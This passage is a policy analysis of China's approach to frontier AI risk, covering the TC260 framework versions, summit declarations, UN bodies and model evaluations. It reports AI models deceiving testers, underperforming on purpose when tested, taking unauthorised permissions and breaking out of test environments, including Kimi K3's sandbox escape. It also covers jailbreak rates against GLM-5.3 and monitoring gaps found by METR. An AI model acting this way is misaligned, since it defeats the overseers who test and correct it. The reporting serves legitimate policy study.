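China has long wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, because each country has one vote there and developing countries have the majority. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has some sympathy with China's reasons. In a speech published by the United Nations, he warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". At the Shanghai conference, he said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, and he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

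In 2024 UN members agreed on a Global Digital Compact, which led to two new bodies. Neither can impose rules. The General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 over American objections, and the panel studied the Hugging Face breach. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries.

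The UN panel began with loss of control, so the UN bodies have not simply added weight to the development agenda. Frontier risk now has a place in a process that China takes part in and supports. Attention to it had been declining at the summits, and the United States, whose companies build the most capable models, had opposed the panel.

### Did the summits come closer to China's agenda?

The main texts of the four summits compare as follows:

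| Text | Signatories | China | US | UK | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Main subject |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | One of three goals, under "safety" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Work on "severe risk" thresholds |
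| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Yes | No | No | No thresholds |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent |

The summits' wording did move towards China's. The New Delhi signatories want affordable access to AI, open-source applications and "wide-scale adoption", all of which would fit easily into AI Plus. They promise to respect "national sovereignty", a phrase that Beijing uses often and that does not appear in the Bletchley declaration. The New Delhi text does not mention human rights, which the Bletchley governments twice promised to protect.

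That does not make the text a Chinese victory. India wrote the agenda, and poorer countries have their own reasons to care more about affordable AI than about models that only a few companies can build. The declaration omits China's complaints about monopolies and technology controls, and its emphasis on voluntary, industry-led measures suits the American government at least as well as the Chinese one. A simpler explanation is that ninety governments could sign only a text that none of them objected to, and the American and Chinese governments both want people to adopt AI quickly and do not want foreigners to write their rules.

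Translation accounts for a little of the change, since a Chinese official would probably read "security" in the New Delhi text as *anquan*, which also means "safety", and might not notice that "safety" was missing. But "risk" and "frontier" have good Chinese equivalents, and the governments left those words out too.

The summits ended up addressing frontier risk less than China's own policy documents do. Xi's 2023 initiative and the official risk catalogue both deal with human control of AI, but the New Delhi declaration does not. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to discuss loss of control in Geneva could find more support in Beijing's documents than in that declaration, the last text the summit governments signed.

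## Whether Chinese official views are moving toward frontier risk

Chinese official documents have become more explicit about frontier risk each year. Between September 2024 and September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and uncontrollable AI went from being the subject of one sentence to being the subject of one of the framework's five principles. Some analysts conclude that Chinese officials are coming to share the fears behind the Bletchley summit. Others think the officials have only borrowed the vocabulary and still put political security first.

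### Three versions of the framework

The main changes were these:

| Subject | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility, last on the list of risks | A principle of governance | Still a principle; deception and disobedience also listed as faults of models |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | AI might copy itself | AI might copy itself after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI already shows signs of improving itself |
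| Help with weapons | AI could help non-experts | Terrorists could get knowledge through AI that retrieves documents | Call for agreed rules on catastrophic risks |
| Open-weight models | Flaws pass to models built on them | Criminals could train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and an appendix on managing them |

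TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has one sentence on loss of control, which comes after its discussion of discrimination and disruption of the social order. That sentence describes how AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The framework classes this as an ethical risk. Its remedies for ethical risks are to screen training data for discrimination and to give AI in key sectors good emergency controls, neither of which would do much about a model that was copying itself to other servers.

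A year later the drafters of version 2.0 added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website said the principle was about risks to human survival and mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The drafters also proposed measures including circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a rule that people should keep the final decision at critical stages (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

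Version 3.0 treats part of the problem as a defect in existing models, and TC260 lists it with hallucinations in the first group of risks. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that did badly on purpose when they noticed a test. It also cites models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It names no company, but the breakout closely resembles the Hugging Face breach.

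The section on agents is the largest addition. It covers agents that may misuse their permissions, misunderstand their goals, call tools that an attacker has tampered with, or rely on corrupted memory. It also describes an agent that starts with a legitimate task, breaks the rules and decides by itself to attack a network. Western developers test for much the same behaviour.

Version 1.0 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it said developers should keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. The retrieval that version 2.0 warns about undermines this remedy, because a model can look up documents that were left out of its training data.

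On open-weight models, which anyone can download, the drafters have moved closer to Western critics. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of these models, though they found its remedy, more assessment of security flaws, unsatisfying. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can update every copy. The same paragraph also criticises closed models, because only the company designs the safeguards and outsiders cannot easily check them. Both criticisms are fair, but they also suit the Chinese government, since China's leading AI companies publish their weights and its security minister regards closed models as a tool of monopoly.

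The list of dangers has grown much longer and more serious in two years, but development is still the top priority. In version 3.0, promoting AI innovation is the "first task" (第一要务), and the English edition of version 1.0 already included the instruction to "Prioritize the innovative development of AI".

### What "loss of control" covers

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is nearly as broad as *anquan*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Chinese writers had no established definition of *shikong* for AI. According to the glossary, the word can mean that a person or machine stops following the rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage them.

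TC260 has used the phrase for very different events. In version 1.0 it covers failures in finance, energy or traffic systems after misuse or an outside attack. In version 2.0 it also covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons. In version 3.0 it includes a chain of accidents set off by one malfunctioning robot in a fleet. The examples from versions 1.0 and 3.0 would be familiar to a work-safety inspector and do not depend on the idea of superintelligence.

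An official who promises to prevent loss of control could therefore mean any of these. But the broad usage does not account for everything in the framework, which also describes AI that copies itself and tries to seize power from people. That is neither a workplace accident nor a problem of political content, except in the sense that an AI outside human control would also be outside the Party's control.

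### What "non-binding" means

A Chinese company can ignore the framework without breaking the law. Version 1.0 was neither a compulsory regulation nor a national standard, as DataGuidance's *China* explains, and version 3.0 is also guidance. The government still played a large part in producing version 3.0. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says the internet regulator guided the work and lists the regulator's own data and technology centre among the drafters. Companies also took part, as Alibaba and Huawei had in version 2.0.

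Regulators may use guidance of this kind to judge companies, so a company that expects an inspection has a reason to follow it. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products.

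TC260 can also turn parts of the framework into technical standards, which regulators can then enforce. Four months after version 1.0 came out, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to make this kind of guidance binding much faster than the United States, where the government's AI risk framework is also voluntary.

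The standards they describe as already in force were for labelling AI-generated content. Labels help people recognise a fake video, but they don't stop a model from helping someone make a virus. When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data centre, said that China still lacked routine expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

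### How scientists brought the concern to the government

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how they gained influence through international meetings and statements. For example, when the British government invited prominent Chinese experts to Bletchley, it became easier for them to argue at home that catastrophic risk was a respectable subject for policy.

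Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. Zeng had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. MIRI, an American research group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, quotes a later interview in which Zeng said a superintelligent system might see humans "as humans see ants".

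From October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings, brought Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists together with Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework, published six months later, covered most of these dangers. The dialogues may have influenced it, though TC260's drafters could have found the same ideas in many other places.

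Yao also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) with the government adviser Xue Lan and the Tsinghua professor Zhang Yaqin. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Two months later, the Party's leaders promised AI safety oversight at the Third Plenum.

These scientists gained an institution in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched alongside the Paris summit. It presented itself as China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its focus on catastrophic risk makes it more like the early British institute than like several newer ones. Singer and colleagues consider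 the launch a significant victory for people who had warned about these risks for years.

It is a limited victory, because the association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to test models itself, although some of its members do. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible, but suspect that the government mostly wanted a voice in international discussions. One member, an industry ministry centre with little record in AI safety, may be there to represent development interests.

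Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the new World AI Cooperation Organization will replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That would shift the role from a body set up by people who worry about catastrophe to one whose planned work is mostly about development.

The internet regulator also hosts discussion of frontier risk at the World Internet Conference, which it organises. At the November 2025 conference, Zeng and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report by about 40 experts, who called for international agreement on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development", shared early warnings, and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. These proposals go further than anything in the four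 summit declarations. But the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. The consultancy Concordia AI concludes in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that experts rather than political leaders were still driving the discussion.

State bodies treated frontier risks differently in the same month. The industry ministry's think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority after weighing severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Someone with the frontier-risk view would object that immature technology is no reason to give an irreversible disaster lower priority.

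The think tank took cyberattacks much more seriously. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. Three days later the State Council's information office published an arms control white paper that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". This was apparently the first central government policy document to do so. The white paper's sections on nuclear and biological weapons did not mention AI.

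Some Chinese experts want the state to have much stronger powers. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed that the State Council should be able to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law.

### What China's leaders have said

Senior leaders have spoken about the danger several times since the start of 2025:

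- On 21 January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. Ding wanted the UN to lead work on robust rules, so that AI would not become a "Pandora's Box".
- In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for AI laws and risk monitoring at the Politburo study session that also called for superiority in AI.
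- In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai AI conference that countries should agree on a global governance framework as soon as possible.
- On 30 January 2026 Xi led another Politburo session, this time on the industries of the future, for which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) provides a translation. Xi raised loss of control there, but about future technologies in general.
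- On 17 July 2026 Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" over AI.

The statements vary in strength as evidence. Li's remark, at least as MIRI quotes it, is about coordination and could apply to technical standards or trade. Ding plainly warned of danger, but the danger was a race between countries, which is also a standard Chinese complaint about American policy. Xi's July speech is the most important because it was public and specifically about AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, considers it the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control of AI in particular. Until then he had mostly used the more ambiguous word "controllable".

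Specialists who read the speech closely disagree about what it means. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noticed that leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of their speeches, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Arcesati doubts that Xi is worried about alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control also meant preserving people's own judgment and power, which a society could fail to do even if its models obeyed every order.

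The full text of Xi's speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), partly supports both readings. Xi placed security second of four observations, after innovation, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. In the same passage, he objected to countries stretching the concept of national security too far in AI, which is how Beijing describes American export controls. Later in the speech, he compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

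### The argument over convergence

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment are the best-known supporters of the view that Chinese concern about frontier risk is real and growing. They argue that people who help write China's standards have started to take catastrophic risks seriously and might turn that concern into requirements. They don't claim that it has become Beijing's first priority. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that control of political content would probably remain the main reason for binding rules.

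Concordia AI, one of the closest observers of the subject, reported in September 2026 that China's internet regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. This matters because the regulator has power over companies, unlike most of the scientists who worry about these risks.

MIRI makes the most optimistic case, in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The memo is useful as a collection of quotations with their dates. But MIRI has a reason to look for encouraging signs, since its proposed halt would need China's cooperation, and the memo has no similar list of discouraging signs.

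In 2025, China Media Project called the convergence "imagined". Its example was an AI safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Singer had read the pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards. China Media Project replied that 10 of the 17 signatories had helped write the content-testing standard that puts "core socialist values" first. In its view, this standard is a better guide to what the companies meant by "safety and security" in the pledge.

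The China Media Project article is a good warning against relying on a translated word. It is weaker as evidence of the companies' real concerns, since they have to help the regulator if asked and could also be worried about dangerous models. The article also predates versions 2.0 and 3.0 and Xi's remarks about losing control of AI, so it does not cover the strongest evidence on the other side.

Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, writing after all of these, still found that the Chinese officials and scientists who work on frontier risks have little authority. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while Americans debate whether it could threaten humanity.

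The two camps are partly answering different questions. Carnegie and Concordia AI ask whether official concern about frontier risk has increased, and it clearly has. China Media Project and Lee look at which concern takes priority when they conflict, and so far that is still political security or growth. Frontier risk can move from the last line of a list to a principle of governance and still rank behind both.

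### Which evidence can tell the readings apart

Speeches and international bodies are poor evidence that Chinese officials fear advanced AI, because a government that only wanted to look responsible would also give such speeches and set up such bodies. Lu suggests that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign customers and governments that China shares their concerns.

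The framework's warnings about loss of control are somewhat better evidence, since their main audience seems to be Chinese. Sheehan and Singer point out that the regulator released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. TC260 launched version 3.0 at the same annual event.

Binding rules are even better evidence of official priorities, because companies must spend time and money to comply with them. China's mostly address subjects other than frontier risk. The filing tests put political content first, and the labelling rules deal with fakes. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a new regulation on AI companions that bars companies from offering virtual partners to children. These are reasonable subjects for regulation, but none of the rules requires a developer to show that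 a model cannot help make a virus or escape from its servers.

Agents may be the first exception. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines that call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision to the user. A major standards body has since identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. It will be strong evidence for convergence if those standards become compulsory and include tests for deception or escape. If they deal mainly with leaked data and stolen passwords, they will show only that officials want agents to be secure enough for commercial use.

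A Chinese institute with its own budget, computing power and evaluators would also be stronger evidence of a shift toward frontier risk than another declaration, because money and staff are hard to fake. CnAISDA is not yet such an institute, since it uses a university's telephone number and does no testing of its own.

The clearest sign that Chinese official views are moving toward frontier risk would be Beijing stopping a release because the model was too dangerous, at some cost to a Chinese company. Washington has limited releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI on such grounds. The Chinese authorities are not publicly known to have done the same. They might have acted in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times reported the escape in its account of China's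 preparations for loss of control but mentioned no order to withdraw or repair the model.

According to reports, Beijing may limit foreign access to Chinese open models, but such a restriction would not necessarily reflect concern about frontier risk. Arcesati notes that the motive could be fear of what the models might do or fear of giving away Chinese technology. To tell which, one would have to see whether the limits also applied inside China and whether they depended on the models' dangerous capabilities or their commercial value.

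The lack of strong measures so far is also only limited evidence that officials are unconcerned about frontier risk. Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate their uses. Even if they feared superintelligence, they would have had little reason to stop a release in 2024, because no Chinese model came close to it. This explanation becomes less convincing as Chinese models improve. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If Chinese models keep improving for another year or two and the regulator still tests them mainly for political content, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

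## What developers in each system must do, and what they do

Chinese regulators still test models mainly for political content, but a Chinese company could take more precautions than the law requires, and a Western company might not take all the precautions it advertises. The table compares two leading developers. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM models and signed the developers' commitments at Seoul. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

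| | Z.ai | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What must it test before release? | Answers to content questions, political ones first | Severe risks, under EU law; in California, whatever its own published framework promises |
| Who sees the results? | The internet regulator | The European Commission, California's emergency office and, by agreement, outside evaluators |
| What does it publish? | Capability scores, but no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2 | A safety framework, reports on each model and a long risk report with redactions |
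| What is the penalty? | The regulator can block or suspend the service | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million in the EU, whichever is higher; up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Does it release the weights? | Yes | No |

The Chinese penalty is probably heavier, since losing the right to run a chatbot in China would hurt a Chinese company more than a fine of 3 percent of turnover. But under the filing rules, a company risks losing that right mainly over bad content.

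California's law may eventually apply to Z.ai as well. Its main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's testing centre (since renamed CAISSI). Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would pass the threshold in 2028.

### Chinese rules, in force and planned

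The amended Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking Chinese rule on AI risk, but it requires little of developers. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, its article on AI, Article 20, lists things the government will do, such as providing data and computing power and strengthening oversight. It is hard to see how a company could break the article, though regulators could base later rules for developers on it.

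Geopolitechs observed that the internet regulator has preferred to work through technical standards since it issued its rules on generative AI. One planned standard, for grading AI risks, could matter a good deal for frontier models. TC260 invited organisations to help draft it ten days after version 2.0 of the official risk framework came out in September 2025. According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework proposes to grade a system by its level of intelligence, its purpose and how widely people use it. Regulators could use such grades to set stricter duties for the most capable models, which model filing does not do.

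The industry ministry is building its own safety benchmark. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help, according to the news article *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark is to have six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, so the ministry may be building on the regulator's list. Engineers would stress-test models for false output, data leaks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). "Value alignment" could in principle include whether a model deceives its testers, but none of the six dimensions is about weapons or loss of control.

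The plans announced in November 2026 seem closer to the frontier-risk view. A planning commission official surnamed Wang described future laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards for a system's whole life. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, includes a description of the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts to keep AI from escaping human control. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably have to comply with the new rules.

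If the standards apply from the development stage, they would also cover models that companies use only internally. The omission of these models is the largest gap in model filing. But the government has not published a text or a timetable, and the "life cycle" standards could mostly concern clean training data.

China also helps develop international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of the 78 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 are more general. China and several other countries have drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI. As examples, officials cited deepfakes and model poisoning, which are real problems but not catastrophic ones.

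Developers may also have to compensate people whom their models harm. For AI that is only software, China's Supreme People's Court requires victims to prove both that they were harmed and that the provider was at fault. The lawyer Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a physical body. This distinction fits a work-safety approach, but it puts the models most likely to cause a frontier-risk catastrophe under the more lenient rule, because they are software. However, the court's commentary says that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

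### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen companies signed China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December 2024:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant and Volcano Engine, which belongs to ByteDance;
- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older AI and security companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and 360;
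- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

One English translation of the list of first signatories renders DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and gives MiniMax's legal name, Shanghai Xiyu, so English readers could easily miss two of the best-known names. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not on the list.

The Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, have specialists attack their models before each release or update, protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and study frontier risks. Western safety teams do much the same work, but the Chinese commitments give priority to testing how reliable large models are in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. They do not mention weapons, and they mention "uncontrollable elements" only as a subject for research. The companies promised to set "realistic safety risk baselines"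 but did not promise to stop if a model fell below them, although Zhipu had made that promise at Seoul seven months earlier.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety framework comes from a laboratory rather than a company. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for developers to adopt. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and a model that approaches one needs more protection and oversight before work continues. Its red lines mark unacceptable risks, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

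The idea has Western roots. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which introduced the yellow line, presents it as an addition to frameworks like Anthropic's.

The laboratory then tested 18 models against the lines. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ten were Western, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the tests ran on Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports these results:

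- **Cyberattack and uncontrolled AI research:** no model crossed a yellow line.
- **Self-replication and strategic deception:** most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** most models crossed the yellow line.
- **Biological and chemical risks:** the testers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line.

No model crossed a red line. The newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattack, persuasion and collusion between agents.

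This is good evidence that a respected Chinese laboratory can test for the dangers that worry people in London and San Francisco, and publishes what it finds. It also applied the same risk thresholds to both countries' models. But the models it tested are now far behind the frontier, and the laboratory cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. DeepSeek reportedly runs frontier-risk tests without publishing the results. If so, the company may be more careful than it looks, but outsiders cannot check how good the tests are or how the company responds to the results.

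### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes far more. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages, with sections on misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and admitted to a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, notes that the gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

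METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

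METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information. It redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out material that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but the public cannot check the removed evidence and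 has to rely on METR's judgement of it.

The better access led to a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Shanghai AI Laboratory was similarly unsure whether the yellow line for biology, which serves much the same purpose, had been crossed. Neither country has a reliable way to tell when a model has crossed such a line.

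Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to speak of "auditing" a company's safety, because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may have learned the test in training. Cotra also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

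### How Chinese models score

The US government has tested the leading Chinese models since 2025 and has consistently found them behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed as well overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

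Cyberattack is the most thoroughly measured danger. On ExploitBench, a model must build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57 percent in an earlier American run. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code they like, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

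The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no alarms that could affect the outcome, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

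Kimi K3 is therefore much less capable than the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. GLM-5.2's safeguards were better. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI's testers sent, even when they added a public jailbreak. But when they gave it ten attack-building tasks without the malicious wording, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

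What a criminal can do with a model depends on both its ability and its safeguards. The testers switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the models' full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. In July 2026 a criminal could therefore choose between a stronger model that might refuse and a weaker one that probably would not.

Z.ai launched its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's zero out of 41 in the July tests as a sign that "the alarm may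 exceed the threat", but Kimi K3 is less capable than GLM-5.3.

### Are the American tests partisan?

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has warned about open-weight models, so their results need independent support. The US government is not an obviously neutral judge either, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek reported security flaws alongside complaints about censorship, cost and the spread of Chinese models. When the Kimi K3 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to celebrate American leadership.

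There is also a valid technical objection to the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's service might have given different results, so ordinary Z.ai customers may be better protected than these results would indicate. The test is fair for attackers, because someone planning a cyberattack can download the weights for free and avoid Z.ai's servers.

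Several things make it hard to dismiss the results as propaganda:

- Britain's institute got a similar answer. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, the same match that CAISI found with other tests.
- Some of the findings flatter the Chinese models. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, and the testers called it probably more robust than other open-weight models.
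- CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's own published scores on two benchmarks, to make sure that it was running the model properly.
- Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the public tests. A Chinese laboratory that thought the numbers were wrong could publish better ones.

Britain is an American ally and some of CAISI's tests are private, so the evidence is not completely independent. But a partisan tester would be more likely to exaggerate either how dangerous Chinese models are or how far behind they are, and CAISI would find it hard to do both at once. The measurements seem sound, though the choice of what to measure and what officials later say about the results are more political.

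### Releasing the weights

The clearest difference in conduct between the leading Chinese and American developers is that the Chinese developers more often publish their models' weights, though Meta and France's Mistral have also done so.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November with contributions from Z.ai staff, is the best Chinese account of the risks of open-weight models. It starts with the familiar problems that nobody can recall an open model and that attackers can remove its safeguards. It adds that the developer cannot see who is using the model or trace an attack to a user, and that even harmless retraining for a company's own purposes can accidentally weaken safeguards.

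Tse and colleagues also point out that users can remove the labels that mark content as AI-made. The Chinese government requires these labels, but it also encourages developers to publish model weights, which let people avoid the labelling.

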